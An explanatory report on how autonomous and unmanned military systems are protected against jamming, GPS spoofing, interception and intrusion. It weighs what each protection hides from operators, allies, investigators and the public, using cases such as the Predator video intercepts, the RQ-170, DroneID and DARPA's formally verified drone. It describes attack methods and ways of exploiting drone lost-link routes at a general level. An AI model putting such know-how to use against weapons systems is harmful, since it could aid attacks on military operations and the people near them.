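# Transparency and security in autonomous and unmanned military systems

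## The systems, their networks and the people who need to see inside them

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, steered either remotely or by its own software. Armed forces use them in the air, on land and at sea to watch an enemy, move supplies, lay and clear mines, and strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon is setting up a separate headquarters for autonomous warfare and wants it in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

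Nearly all autonomous and unmanned military systems depend on networks, which an enemy can use to attack them. Forces respond by hardening the systems, which means making them more difficult to hack, deceive or disrupt. They encrypt radio links, keep designs secret and restrict who may read a machine's records. Many people have reason to check what these machines do, but some of these measures reduce the number who can.

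### One drone, part by part

The MQ-9 Reaper is an American surveillance-and-strike aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) describes the aircraft as one part of a larger system that includes several aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment and the crews.

A Reaper's sensors include an infrared camera, a daylight television camera, a camera that intensifies faint light, and a laser that measures distance and marks targets for guided bombs and missiles. The crew can watch the video streams separately or fuse them into one picture. The aircraft also carries a synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along the flight path and does not need light.

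Behind the sensors sits the onboard software. On a drone of this type it keeps the aircraft stable, points the cameras and prepares the video for transmission, and on some newer machines it also recognises objects in the picture. Navigation usually combines satellite positioning, such as GPS, with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and so estimate how far the aircraft has moved since its last known position. The inertial estimate drifts, so a long flight without satellite signals becomes steadily less certain of where it is. (The Air Force gives the Reaper's fuel capacity and camera types in its fact sheet and leaves out its navigation and onboard software. Fact sheets are short, and the omission need not be deliberate.)

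The datalink is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the vehicle and data back from it. That data includes telemetry, a stream of information from the vehicle about its own position, state and actions. The Reaper has two links. A small crew near the runway uses a line-of-sight radio link to control take-off and landing. A crew in the continental United States, normally a pilot and a sensor operator, flies the rest of the mission from the control station over a satellite link.

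Finally, the command network connects the control station to the headquarters that assigns the mission, the analysts, and the troops on the ground who receive the video. Ukraine's version is a program named Delta. According to CSIS, Delta takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports sent through chatbots, and its functions include keeping drones out of each other's way and telling friend from foe.

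A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can try to enter or influence it. The Reaper's attack surface extends from the camera lens to computers on another continent, and attackers target different parts of it in different ways.

- Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so that the datalink drops out or the navigation receiver loses its satellites.
- Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a genuine one; a drone that accepts counterfeit satellite signals computes the wrong position and steers by it.
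- Interception leaves the datalink working while an outsider listens in, and if nobody has encrypted the video, the outsider sees what the crew sees.
- Intrusion means getting into the computers themselves, whether in the aircraft, the control station or the command network.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it, such as a pattern on a truck's roof that makes recognition software label the truck a bus.

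The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure, along with human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding mistakes, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. Several of these can look identical on the operator's screen. An aircraft that wanders off course may have a spoofed receiver or a software bug, and finding out which requires information from inside the machine.

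### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes each choice and the machine carries it out. An automated system performs a fixed routine, such as holding an altitude or flying home when the datalink fails. An autonomous system, once started, selects and carries out some of its actions without a human command for each. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, distinguish autonomy from automation by whether the system adapts its actions to its surroundings. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because even an autopilot adjusts to the wind. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on the command relationship between people and machine, the kinds of decision people delegate, and how mature and reliable the machine is. One aircraft can operate with several degrees of autonomy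 at once, with a pilot choosing the route, an autopilot holding the height and software following a moving car.

The vocabulary for weapons is worse. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The US Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this definition depends on the human's role in targeting and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous when a very sophisticated one does not.

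Autonomy and opacity are separate properties. In *Increasing complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX gives the example of older weapons that fire at incoming shells and missiles. These weapons choose their targets with little human help, but the user can usually understand what would set them off because the target profile is fixed and simple (a projectile in the sky) and the user is on the spot. Opacity increases as the target profile becomes more complicated and the user moves further away.

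A further complication is layered autonomy, in which each vehicle, the group of vehicles and the command software that assigns their tasks can all make decisions autonomously. A single drone might plan its own route around a jammer, ten drones might divide a search area among themselves, and the command software might choose which of the ten goes to which target. CSIS covers the vehicle and the command software, and argues that the legal definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software because it increasingly chooses the target.

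Unmanned systems vary in how autonomous they are today. Most still need a link to an operator, and by CSIS's account they fall or drift off course when someone cuts it. A single small strike drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people. CSIS also states that nobody has fielded a vehicle with true end-to-end autonomy, yet it describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, so the first claim depends heavily on what "true" means. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates a change from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

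When several layers are at work, watching one aircraft closely may no longer be enough to explain what it does. Its operator can see that it turned north, but the reason is an assignment that software produced elsewhere.

### Seven audiences

Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, distinguishes internal from external transparency in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), a paper for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Internal transparency is openness towards a force's own operators, commanders and defence personnel, and external transparency is openness towards anyone outside the force. Militaries commit to internal transparency much more readily. When Marijan wrote, 54 states had endorsed a US-led declaration of 2023 that calls for systems "relevant defense personnel" can audit.

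Inside the force, the operator needs to know what the machine is doing now, what it will probably do next, and whether its position and datalink are sound, because the operator may have only seconds to take over. The commander, who decides whether to send the machine and answers for the result, needs to know the conditions under which it works and those under which it fails. Testers want the most detail: design documents, training data, failure records, and lists of models, versions and datasets like those the Pentagon now requires of its software teams, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

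Legislators fund these systems and write the laws that govern them, so they want to know whether a system passed its tests, who approved it and whether anyone is still monitoring it. They seldom need the code, but even this basic information can be hard to get. When Congress's watchdog surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Allies want to know whether a system will recognise their vehicles, because their soldiers may have to operate beside it. Cools and Maathuis warn that secrecy about capabilities creates uncertainty among allied nations. The public pays for these systems and may live where they are used, so people want to know whom the systems can kill, under what rules,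 and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Adversaries also want to know a system's radio frequencies, what its recognition software looks for and which conditions confuse it. Commanders and testers need much of the same information. A table of the weather, terrain and disguises that defeat a drone's target recognition helps a commander use the drone responsibly but also shows an enemy how to hide from it.

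### Explaining, predicting and disclosing

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things, which don't always occur together. Explainability is being able to find out why a system produced a particular output. Predictability is being able to anticipate what it will do. Disclosure is a decision by whoever holds information to release it. Suppose a drone's software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher. An explanation might show that the software reacted to the long tarpaulin on the back. A crew that could predict the software well would have expected mistakes with covered trucks, perhaps without knowing the cause. Disclosure would mean the air force telling others about the cause or the expected mistakes.

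Marijan reports the view that commanders can act lawfully and ethically if they know when a system will work correctly and when it will not, even if they cannot explain how it works. She also quotes an Israeli colonel who is sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wants to follow the critical steps of the process but does not ask what every artificial neuron is doing. This seems right in the middle of an operation, but it is not enough after a wrongful strike. Marijan argues that investigators then need some explanation to tell a malfunction from a human fault. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, asks that a system do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand.

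One common way to explain a complicated model is to fit a simpler one, such as a short decision tree, to its outputs and then examine the simpler model. The simpler model is only an approximation, so it can mislead people about what the original computed.

Secrecy is therefore only one reason these systems are opaque. *Targeting in the Black Box*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, lists three: intentional concealment, technological illiteracy, and a cognitive mismatch between how a model works and how people reason. Disclosure removes the first, and training can reduce the second. But if even a neural network's designers don't understand its workings, an air force could publish all the code without helping readers understand the network much better, and might still give an attacker something to experiment on.

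### Trust that fits the machine

Trustworthiness is a property of a system and of the people who build and run it, while trust is an attitude of the person who relies on the system. Krause describes a British research programme that aims for systems "both trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", which implies that a system can be either one without the other.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. A system can be reliable in one setting and less reliable in another, as in Marijan's example of a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine and is then moved to a desert. If a crew accepts the system's labels as readily in the desert because they were right for months in Ukraine, the crew trusts it too much and may strike the wrong vehicle. A crew that overrides a sound route planner every few seconds trusts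 it too little and loses the time and attention the planner was meant to save. Cools and Maathuis use "automation bias" for both errors, though most researchers reserve the term for excessive trust.

Designers can lead people to trust a machine too much or too little. Krause, drawing on earlier work in human-machine teaming, warns that people tend to over-trust a machine with wide freedom and modest competence, and to underuse a competent machine that is tightly restricted. Attackers can also change a machine's reliability mid-flight through jamming or intrusion, which neither the designer nor the crew controls. Trust that was well calibrated at take-off may be badly wrong an hour later, and the crew can correct it only if they have some way of knowing that conditions have changed.

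Information that some people need about these systems can also reach people who would misuse it. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions might show malicious actors how to poison its data or interfere with its operation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* gives the usual answer, calling for much more transparency about military AI while accepting that sensitive operational information will always need protection. But a single document can call for both transparency and protection, and a protected document may not stay protected. An operator's manual can fall into enemy hands with the control station, and an outsider can intercept telemetry meant for an ally.

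Documents about autonomous warfare already reach the press without official release. The Pentagon memo that set the deadlines for the new command went out on November 30, 2026, to senior officials, combatant commanders and agency directors. By December 2, Vincent had obtained it and published its main points. Bloomberg's reporters also read the revised targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but which the Pentagon does not release. The memo's dates and nominations would be of little help to someone trying to jam a drone, but a test report on what blinds a drone's cameras could leak the same way.

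## How drones are protected against jamming, spoofing and intrusion, and what each protection hides

### Encrypted links

Encryption scrambles a signal so that only a receiver with the right key can read it. The Predator, an American armed surveillance drone, received its commands over an encrypted channel but for years sent its video back unencrypted. In July 2009 US forces found drone video files on a captured militant's laptop, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), an AFP report. Insurgents had used programs such as SkyGrabber, $25.95 Russian software sold online for picking up films and music from satellite broadcasts. They could see what a drone was filming and keep track of it, but there was no evidence that they could steer it. The US government had known about the flaw since the 1990s but had assumed that its adversaries could not exploit it.

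Schneier, in *Intercepting Predator Video*, calls it naive to ridicule the military for leaving the video unencrypted. He argues that scrambling the video is easy but managing the keys is hard, because someone has to produce them, guard them, carry them to every aircraft and ground terminal, and destroy them afterwards. The terminals also become controlled equipment, and every soldier who uses one needs a security clearance. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on a Columbia University computer-science blog, suggests that key management may have been a reason, along with cost and the difficulty of encrypting video when the Predator was designed, though both accounts are outsiders' reconstructions.

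A commentator in Fox Business' *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks* offered a different defence. He suggested that the military may have thought live video not worth encrypting because it loses its value so fast, since a man who recognised his own roof on the screen would have no time to react before the missile arrived. That may be true of a strike, but it is less convincing for surveillance, where days of saved footage would show an insurgent group which roads and houses the Americans were interested in.

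Open video also had uses. ROVER is a family of portable terminals that show troops on the ground the video from aircraft overhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how a controller named Hunt heard a colleague read out a target coordinate from the crew of a B-1B bomber. Hunt compared it with the bomber's sensor feed in his ROVER eyepiece and realised that it was wrong. The bomber had people aboard, but the same check works with a drone, provided a second person can see the video. If the feed had been encrypted and Hunt's terminal had lacked the key, he could not have checked the coordinate against it.

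Encrypting the fleet took years. A defence official told reporters in December 2009 that the military had "taken care of" the problem, but in 2012 Stars and Stripes, citing *Wired*, reported that over half of the Predators and Reapers were still broadcasting without encryption. Allies waited longer for compatible equipment. In January 2026, more than sixteen years after the discovery of the laptop, L3Harris (2026), which makes the ROVER terminals, announced that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had approved two models for use with a particular security module. With State Department approval, coalition partners can now buy an upgrade that lets their equipment work with US troops who are using NSA encryption, which the company says they could not do before. L3Harris is advertising a product, however, and allies may have received some American video by other routes.

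Small drones in Ukraine went through a similar change much faster. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a cheap, agile aircraft, usually armed, that a pilot flies through video goggles. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, interviewed 38 people for the Australian Army Research Centre, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. One interviewee explained that troops under attack could pick up an early FPV's analogue video on a portable receiver and see which target the drone was heading for. Digital links with built-in protection, including rapid changes of frequency, have made this much harder, but analogue video is still in use. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, found that units still intercept enemy video to coordinate their countermeasures.

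Even perfect encryption hides only the content of a transmission, so an enemy can still detect the signal and look for the sender. Watling notes that teams flying reconnaissance drones reveal themselves through their radio emissions and cannot move quickly because they have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment.

### Resisting false positions

The best-known claim of spoofing concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone that Iran put on display, largely intact, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had cut the aircraft's communications and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

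The Iranian account remains disputed. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to counterfeit than civilian ones, and a false position should also have conflicted with the drone's inertial sensors. But nobody outside the two governments knows how the Sentinel's software handled such a conflict. Flight records might settle the dispute, but the United States has not published any, and Iran has not released evidence that outsiders could check.

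Half a year later, Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin showed that one part of the idea works on civilian equipment. At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The drone's receiver computed that it was rising, the autopilot descended to correct the error, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. In 2013 the group used the same approach, with the owner's consent, to lead a yacht in the Mediterranean off course while its instruments showed it on course. Neither test involved a military receiver, so we can't infer from them what happened over Iran.

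Encrypted military signals let an authorised receiver reject forgeries, and special antennas can suppress a signal that arrives from the wrong direction. The drone's software can also compare the position it gets from satellites with other estimates. Watling describes one-way attack drones in Ukraine that combine satellite and inertial navigation with terrain tracking and visual odometry. Terrain tracking matches the height of the ground below to a stored map, and visual odometry estimates movement from the way the ground shifts between camera frames.

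Encrypted satellite signals raise the problem of keys again, because an ally without an authorised receiver cannot use them. Combining several position estimates can hide disagreement between them. The operator may see a single position on the map, with no indication that the software has just discarded the satellite fix and is relying on the camera. Designers can avoid this by displaying the disagreement, which also gives the crew a warning that a plain GPS receiver could not provide, though crews may not notice it or act on it.

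Europe's Galileo satellites protect civilian users against forged navigation messages without requiring them to keep anything secret. The satellites attach an authentication code to their civilian messages, and any suitable receiver can check it using published information. Knowing how the check works does not help anyone forge a new message. The check does not prevent jamming, however, and an attacker can still mislead receivers by recording and rebroadcasting genuine signals.

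### When the link fails

Larger drones carry a lost-link routine, which the crew loads in advance and the aircraft follows if jamming or a fault cuts the datalink. The aircraft might circle until the link returns, or fly home along a set route. These routines differ between aircraft, and in the United States operators have often had to agree on them with the aviation authority case by case.

A predictable route makes the airspace safer. Controllers who know it can move other aircraft out of the way, and the drone's crew knows where to look for it. While the link is down, the plan may be the only information anyone on the ground has about the drone.

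An enemy can also exploit the route a drone is programmed to fly when it loses communications. Jamming may be enough to send the drone onto that route, and someone who has learned it then knows roughly where the drone will go and perhaps where its crew is based. Iran's disputed account of the RQ-170 relies on this sequence, in which the drone loses communications and then heads home. A force therefore has reason to keep its routes secret, but air traffic controllers and allied pilots can't avoid a route they don't know. Crews can manage much of this conflict by sharing the route with the people who use the same airspace and changing it between missions, because controllers need only the current route and an enemy benefits most from one that stays the same for months.

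All of this assumes that the drone follows the plan. On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at its Patuxent River base in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the ground crew lost contact, FlightGlobal reported. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control after switching to another ground station, which took about half an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum. The magazine also reported that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said that the Fire Scout was about 40 miles from the city, and the Federal Aviation Administration learned that the aircraft belonged to the Navy.

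The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout flights. Nobody suggested an attack, but for those thirty minutes a copy of the planned route would have misled any controller who relied on it.

Army operators lost an RQ-7 Shadow during training in southern Arizona on January 31, 2017. A hiker found it ten days later in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles away. Fortune (2017) gives the drone's normal range as 77 miles. Such figures usually describe how far the link to the operators reaches, and a drone with fuel left can fly well beyond that.

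### Jamming and the pilot's view

Drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link. Watling reports that electronic warfare, which includes jamming and intercepting signals, can keep radio-controlled FPVs out of part of the battlefield. Both sides hunt drone pilots, and as the pilots move back from the front, their drones have less reach. FPV pilots also need nearly instantaneous video. A ground robot moving at 12 to 15 km/h can tolerate a two-second video delay, but an FPV with that delay would probably crash.

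Published success rates are low:

- Watling and Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, drew on visits to Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025. The article *Engines of war* gives RUSI's figure as 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failing to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location.
- Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the effectiveness of FPVs at typically 20 to 50 percent, based on Ukrainian sources, and warns that the data are fragmentary.
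- For long-range strike drones, Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate that about 10 percent get through to well-defended targets.

These figures don't isolate the effect of jamming. Weather, pilot error, nets and gunfire also stop FPVs, and the 10 percent figure mostly concerns air defences. "Reaching" a target may also not mean the same thing as being "effective" against it. But if half or more of the drones fail, armies have an obvious reason to want machines that can carry on without a pilot.

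The simplest version is called pixel lock. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software steers the drone towards that patch of the image for the last part of the flight, even if the video drops out. Under the Pentagon definition quoted earlier, this alone would not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. But once the video is lost, the pilot cannot see the final approach, so nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into the camera's view or the software switches from a truck to the shed beside it.

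Ukrainian pilots have been unenthusiastic about pixel lock. "My pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed," an experienced commander told Watling. The commander said it makes the drones much less effective except against certain kinds of target. It helps against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. Jamming therefore gives the army a reason to adopt more autonomy, even though its pilots prefer to fly the drones themselves. Their preference for a tool that works also serves the public interest in human supervision, but better software could change that.

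Other drones fly without a pilot. Both armies use what Watling calls powered bombs, which fly to a location by the navigation methods described above or home in on the target's radio emissions. Ukrainian units told him that these weapons have a low success rate and are easy to intercept. They are still worth firing in quantity, because they force the enemy to use up interceptors and reveal its air defences. They can fly in radio silence, sending no telemetry that the enemy could detect. Without telemetry, the side that launched a drone knows where it was sent but may never learn what it hit.

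A second drone can restore some of that view. Molloy describes Russian teams in which a reconnaissance drone finds a Ukrainian gun, a Lancet attack drone strikes it, and the reconnaissance drone stays overhead to film the result. The commander can see the outcome, but the film would not show why a drone had chosen one vehicle over another. The commander also needs a working link to the reconnaissance drone, and the enemy may be jamming that link too.

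Watling found that the jamming that protects an advancing unit also degrades its own drones, and that friendly-fire losses follow when units fail to coordinate. During an assault, some Ukrainian commanders accept this disruption to their drones and turn to unguided artillery, which needs no radio link.

In its 2022 AI policy, the British Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy allowed that involvement to be either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Heavy jamming removes real-time supervision when it would matter most. Only the preset limits remain, so it becomes much more important to choose the right area, time limit and target description before launch.

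### A cable instead of a radio

Fibre-optic control lets a drone keep a link to its operator without exposing that link to radio jamming. The drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable. According to Molloy, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, documented Russian fibre-optic drones on March 7, 2024, and Ukrainians had reproduced the technique a week later. One of her interviewees dates his company's first fibre-optic drone to 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000.

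In January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 km. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 km, and of Russian efforts to reach 65 km. Because the video doesn't depend on a radio signal, the pilot can keep watching as the drone flies down a corridor or into a basement. This protection improves the operator's view and reduces only the enemy's, because the enemy can no longer intercept the video to see where the drone is going.

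Controlling drones by cable has practical drawbacks. The spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosives. Cables catch on trees, which forced drones in Russia's wooded Kursk region to fly slowly enough for Ukrainian soldiers to shoot them down with shotguns. Watling says both armies can still find and strike pilots who use cables. Price may be the biggest constraint. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350.

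Satellite links are another way to keep a person watching. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers began fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers around January 2026, and that the terminals extended the range of Russian FPVs. Molloy also describes drones with Ukrainian SIM cards that pilots control over the ordinary mobile phone network. In both cases the pilot's view depends on a company that could, in principle, cut it off.

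Jamming gives armies a strong incentive to adopt onboard autonomy but doesn't make it inevitable. Whether an army adopts it depends on the price of cable, how much delay the vehicle can tolerate, and whether software can match a pilot with a clear video feed.

### Sealing the hardware

When a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy can recover its computers. In 2014 Iran exhibited what it called a copy of a captured RQ-170, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials linked to the same design. Engineers add anti-tamper measures to slow such copying. They can encrypt the stored software, disable the diagnostic connections used at the factory, program the processor to reject unapproved code, and have the drone erase its encryption keys if someone opens the case.

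These measures delay an enemy. *Engines of war* says that if Ukrainian drones with advanced software fell into Russian hands, the encryption on the chip "would take valuable time to unpick". Even a short delay may be enough, because Molloy reports that developers of long-range Ukrainian drones make major modifications every four to six weeks. An enemy that needs three months to read a captured chip may learn about a design that has already changed.

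Anti-tamper protection also makes it harder for the owner to inspect the drone. A mechanic who cannot read the memory cannot find out why the autopilot failed. A tester may be unable to confirm that the software inside is the version that passed its trials. After a crash, investigators may recover a computer that has wiped itself. Foreign buyers are in the weakest position, since they can own the aircraft while the manufacturer or its government keeps the keys. Armed forces publish very little about anti-tamper equipment, so it is hard to say how often these problems occur.

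Some of this loss is avoidable. A processor that accepts only approved code can also produce a signed statement of which version it is running. The owner can then verify the version without extracting the code, and the statement is of little use to someone who steals the drone. Owners can also insist on a separate maintenance key. The purchase contract needs to cover this, because it may be impossible to add access to a sealed computer after delivery.

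### Software with a proof

Encryption and seals can both fail if the software behind them has a flaw. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an example that Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, a contractor to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, demonstrated with an ordinary quadcopter. Hackers got in through a weakness in the video camera's software, overwrote the encryption keys for the command link, and flew the drone to their own base. Encryption didn't protect the link because no effective barrier separated the camera from the keys.

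DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) set out to build drones in which such an intrusion could not spread. It used formal verification, in which engineers specify exactly what a piece of software must do and must never do, then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code complies. The proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, not just those that someone thought to test.

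The central component was seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program that controls which memory other programs can use and which of them can communicate. The engineers described the drone's whole software architecture in a model that listed the permitted connections. They checked the model for security properties, then used tools to build the final system from it. An attacker who takes over the camera program in such a system controls only that program, because the microkernel blocks any connection that the model does not list.

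Kathleen Fisher, the founding manager of the HACMS programme, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it used two aircraft. Researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter that all of them could use. Boeing's engineers then transferred the results to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot and that only Boeing's people could access.

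A "red team" of professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft at the start of the work and again as it went on. At first, DARPA says, the team could take over the systems remotely. In later rounds the organisers gave the attackers a head start. *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4, says the red team was given an ordinary Linux system to attack from on the quadcopter, running in an isolated compartment. On the helicopter, according to AcaWiki's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, attackers received root access (full administrative control) to part of the system. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says they had six weeks, and more access than real attackers could expect. Fisher told its author that the attackers could not "break out and disrupt the operation in any way".

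At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots aboard. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, in which the helicopter flew its course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA later brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, where visitors also failed to take it over.

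The Air & Space Forces report overstates the case when it calls the quadcopter "unhackable". Most of the accounts come from the sponsor and the developers, and six weeks of failed attacks do not rule out a later success. The proof is stronger evidence than the failed attacks, but it covers only particular software and assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. A verified drone can still have its link jammed, accept a false position if its navigation design permits it, or mistake a tractor for a tank.

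Within that scope, the hardening makes inspection easier. To find out whether the camera can send commands to the flight controls, a tester can check the list of permitted connections and the proof that the microkernel enforces it, without reading all of the camera's code. The seL4 developers released the microkernel as open source in July 2014, so outsiders can examine it too. Attackers can also read the code, but the protection does not depend on keeping it secret. Boeing did not have to publish the Little Bird's own flight software to gain these benefits.

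However, isolating software doesn't show what happens inside its compartment. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its engineers ran software for coordinating several drones on top of seL4, in a simulation that included real hardware. They put the unmodified software in a secure compartment and gained guaranteed control over everything that went in or out. The compartment's boundary would be a good place to record the software's orders, but isolation would make the reasons for those orders neither clearer nor more obscure.

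### DroneID and the exposed pilot

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small civilian drones, built its DroneID feature so that police and airport staff could find whoever is flying a drone near a runway. The drone regularly broadcasts its serial number, its position and its operator's position. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope to pick up these broadcasts.

Both armies in Ukraine then used DJI drones. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked the company for help and accused Russian forces of exploiting its products. Ukrainians feared that AeroScope was leading Russian artillery to their pilots. DJI had at first said that DroneID broadcasts were encrypted, but later conceded that they were not. In 2023 researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center confirmed that outsiders could read the operator's location from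 them. Nobody knows how many pilots died because of DroneID, since an army can also find a pilot from the radio link itself.

DroneID worked as its designers intended, but it became dangerous when soldiers used it in war zones, where armed enemies could receive the broadcast. Encryption would have limited who could read it, but every police force and airport would then have needed keys, and with so many holders, a key would probably have reached an army eventually. The better remedy for a military user is to switch off the broadcast of the pilot's position in a war zone and send the drone's location to friendly forces another way. A civilian airport has good reasons to want the broadcast left on.

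### The protections compared

| Protection | Threat met | View lost | View gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted video and commands | Interception; false commands | Troops and allies without keys lose the picture | Holders of keys can rely more on what they receive |
| Navigation defences | Spoofing and jamming of satellite signals | Crews may not know which source produced the position; some allies lack authorised receivers | Crews can see a warning when sources disagree, if designers display it |
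| Secret lost-link routes | Ambush or capture after jamming | Other airspace users cannot anticipate the drone | None; sharing the route with controllers restores their view |
| Radio silence and onboard autonomy | Jamming; location of the crew or drone by its signals | Operators lose live supervision and often the result | None from the drone itself; a second drone may film the outcome |
| Fibre-optic control | Jamming and interception | The enemy loses the video feed | Pilots keep a live picture, even indoors |
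| Anti-tamper measures | Copying and alteration of captured equipment | Mechanics, testers, investigators and foreign buyers may be unable to look inside | Owners can verify the software version, if the design provides for it |
| Formally verified software | Intrusion that spreads from one component to another | Little, if any | Testers can check which components can affect one another |
| Switching off DroneID | Location of the pilot through the broadcast | Police and airports lose an easy means of identification | None |

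## When telling people how a system works helps an attacker

The seL4 microkernel protects a drone even from an enemy who has read all of its code, but a secret route for drones that lose their control link stops offering protection once an enemy learns it. Cryptographers argued in the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and computer security still relies on this principle. It applies only partly to weapons, because target-recognition software works very differently from a cipher.

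### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher system in his essay *La Cryptographie Militaire*. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that no harm should follow if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

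The principle divides a system into a method and a key. Thousands of people may need to know the method, and it is slow to change, so an enemy will eventually learn it. The key is short, and an army can replace it in minutes. An army should therefore choose a method that stays secure even when everyone knows it, and rely only on the secrecy of the key.

Security by obscurity means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) makes the case against it for readers who work on AI. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and an attacker may find it anyway while the owner feels safer than he is. Openness also brings in outsiders who look for flaws, and companies now pay them for what they find. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses a new cipher, it requires every competitor to publish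 its design so that rivals can try to break it. Designers elsewhere then learn which mistakes to avoid.

Hall and colleagues also value a clear statement of what a system does *not* protect against, so that users know when not to rely on it. A commander deciding whether to send a drone into fog needs such a statement.

Hall and colleagues call the idea that hiding a design helps to protect it "in a technical sense *correct*", since an attacker must first work out what he is facing. If engineers have already built the strongest protections they can, withholding the design may add a little more. Hall and colleagues object to making secrecy the main protection, but they do not ask owners to publish everything immediately. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a delay that allows time for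 a repair. Hall and colleagues also repeat Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

### The military reply

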